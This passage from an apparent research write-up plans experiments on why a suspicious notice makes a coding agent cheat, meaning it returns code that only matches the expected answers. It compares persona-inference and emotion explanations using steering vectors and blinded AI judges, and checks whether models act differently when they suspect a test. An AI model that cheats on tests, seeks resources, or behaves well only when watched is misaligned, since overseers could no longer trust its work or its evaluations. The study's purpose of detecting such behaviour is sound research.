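| Kind notice about past shortcuts | +14 | +1 | +6 |
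| Harsh but uninformative notice | +1 | +14 | +8 |
| Suspicious notice after a careful engineer's biography | +4 | +14 | +9 |
| Suspicious notice after a corner-cutter's biography | +2 | +21 | +16 |
| Suspicious notice, persona reading reset | +1 | +14 | +8 |
| Suspicious notice, "desperate" reading reset | +14 | +1 | +6 |
| Rereading reports (trait profile) | −17 | −4 | −9 |

The base model's results are the same in all three patterns. On a plain transcript, the notice raises the log odds of the shortcut by 0.7 in the base model and 0.8 in the chat model. A reaction learned only in post-training is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but persona inference and emotion both predict it.

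In the steering arm, the experimenter makes a persona vector and a "desperate" vector from unrelated texts and calibrates each to raise cheating by 15 points. The persona vector lowers rereading by 18 points and the "desperate" vector by 4.

In the persona inference column, the effect depends on what the notice reveals about the agent. It nearly disappears when the notice is random, but a kind notice that reveals past shortcuts produces almost the full effect. The notice adds little to a full biography of either character. Rereading falls by about as much as it does with the persona vector, and resetting the persona reading removes nearly all the extra cheating. An implied request could also explain why a random notice has almost no effect, but it wouldn't easily explain the fall in rereading or the reset result.

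In the emotion column, cheating depends on how hurtful the notice is. Telling the model that a script chose the notice softens the insult but leaves two-thirds of the effect, and the kind notice has almost no effect. The suspicious notice roughly triples the odds of cheating for both the careful engineer and the corner-cutter, so its effect in percentage points is larger after the corner-cutter's biography, where persona inference predicts almost no effect. Rereading falls slightly, which matches the "desperate" vector. Resetting the persona reading changes little, so the emotion seems to be separate from the character.

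In the mixed case, the notice favours the corner-cutter with a likelihood ratio of 4 and also multiplies each character's odds of cheating by 1.9. The change in character alone would raise cheating by about 6 percentage points and the emotional effect alone by about 8, and together they raise it by 15. The kind and harsh notices isolate these two effects, as do the two resets. If weaker doses of the two vectors are calibrated separately to raise cheating by 6 and 8 points, applying both should lower rereading by about 9 points, as the notice does.

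No single arm would justify these verdicts. The 5-point effect of the random notice in the mixture, for example, could also come from persona inference in a model that doubts the explanation, or from an emotional effect that the explanation has weakened. The kind and harsh notices rule out both alternatives, because each notice has an effect that only one route predicts.

### Which arms to run first

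The first step is to run the same prompt twice as if it were two conditions, which should show no difference. Kaplan did this with 40 versions of the models. On the self-interest questions, the 95% interval for the difference wrongly excluded zero in two of the 40 versions, as expected by chance. Researchers should also use a pilot to check that the agent cheats sometimes but not always, and that the controls work.

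The next step is to test the suspicious notice with the facts fixed. If an equivalence test shows that its effect is negligible, there is little to explain, although two routes could still be cancelling each other out. If there is an effect, the kind, harsh and random notices should be tested next, because they distinguish the main explanations well and don't require access to the model's activations. The biographies come after those notices. Together, these prompt arms have ten conditions, which means 10,000 runs at 1,000 per condition, before adding placebos.

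The trait profile needs new tasks and many more runs, so it is worth building only once the prompt arms have produced a clear effect. The base model and steering arms come next. Resetting the persona reading should come last because it requires a direction that has already worked in the steering arm.

An experimenter who can use a model only through a company's interface can still run all the prompt arms and the trait profile. Steering and resets require access to the model's activations, and the base model arm requires the company to offer the base model too. In the invented study, the remaining arms would still separate the three patterns, but they couldn't show whether the effect depends on a persona representation. The experimenter could test that on an open-weight model with a similar pattern of results, but the closed model might work differently.

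Companies can also change a model without changing its name. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same interface, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Even with fixed weights, Kaplan's scores for an unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers. The experimenter should run all the conditions during the same period and in random order. If the neutral runs came first and the suspicious runs a week later, the effect of an update could easily be mistaken for an effect of tone.

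### Blind scoring and advance predictions

Running the agent's function on new inputs will expose code that only returns the expected answers. But an honest repair that failed may also give wrong results, so someone has to read the code to tell the two apart. That person shouldn't know which notice the agent received, and the experimenter should first remove any comments that refer to it.

An AI judge can do most of the scoring, provided people score a sample of the runs themselves without seeing its verdicts. The judge's instructions need to stay fixed. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two judges instructions in two wordings with the same meaning, and the majority verdict changed for several of the ten questions. More runs won't solve this problem. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), error from the choice of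 judge, prompt and temperature doesn't shrink as the number of items grows. Rescoring some of the runs with another judge and another set of instructions would show how much the choice of judge and instructions affects the scores.

Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel out in a comparison if they affect both sides equally. In the coding study, they may affect the two sides differently. If the suspicious notice makes the agent explain its code more carefully, a judge that is lenient towards well-explained code will miss more cheating in the runs with that notice. The judge should therefore see the code without the agent's explanations.

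Unfinished runs should be counted separately. Kaplan placed 100 examples of harmful medical advice in Qwen3.5-9B's prompt, written as if the model had given the advice itself. The model then reached its token limit before answering 55 of 790 test questions, compared with none after 100 examples of correct advice. If a suspicious notice had a similar effect, leaving out the unfinished runs could bias the cheating rate.

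Before collecting data, the experimenter should extend the trait profile's predictions to every arm and fix the equivalence bounds, the scoring rules and the number of runs. Otherwise there are too many ways to find a favourable result. *Hidden Measurement Error* cites a re-evaluation of AI-labelled data in which deliberately choosing the model and prompt could reverse the direction of 68% of significant effects.

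Choosing an outcome because it changed most in a pilot also exaggerates the effect. Kaplan's preliminary run covered seven kinds of behaviour, and the rate at which the model declined chances to gain resources or influence fell by about 18 points. When Kaplan wrote new questions about that behaviour, the rate fell by 12 points. The coding study should likewise use new tasks and wordings after the pilot.

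### Checking whether the model notices the test

A suspicious notice may make the agent think it is being tested, which could change its behaviour whatever character it infers. To check for this, Kaplan had AI judges rate how much each question looked like a test. The average was 6 out of 7, but the questions that looked most like tests didn't show smaller changes in behaviour than the others. Kaplan also counted how often the models' written reasoning mentioned being tested. This happened on 11% to 15% of the questions for both the unmodified Qwen and the versions trained on medical advice.

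With the 100 harmful examples in the prompt, the figure rose to 75%. The examples ought to be strong evidence of a harmful character, yet the model's answers about self-interest stayed within 2.5 points of those it gave after correct examples. It is hard to tell whether this counts against persona inference, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave well whatever its context implies about its character.

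In the coding study, the experimenter should count how often the agent mentions being tested under each notice. The search terms need to be tried out first, because Kaplan's original list also counted cases where the model was only "evaluating" its options. A low count is only weak evidence that the agent didn't suspect a test, since it may suspect one without writing it down.

Dropping the runs that mention a test would be a mistake. Suppose the agent cheats in 168 of 1,000 runs with the suspicious notice, and 200 of the honest runs mention a test. Without those 200, the cheating rate rises from 16.8% to 21%, although the agent's behaviour hasn't changed.

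A better design has two versions of each task, one that looks like ordinary work and one that is obviously a test, and assigns them at random. If the tone effect is similar in both, suspicion of a test probably doesn't explain it. If the effect appears only in the obvious tests, the agent may be responding to the test rather than to what the notice implies about its character.
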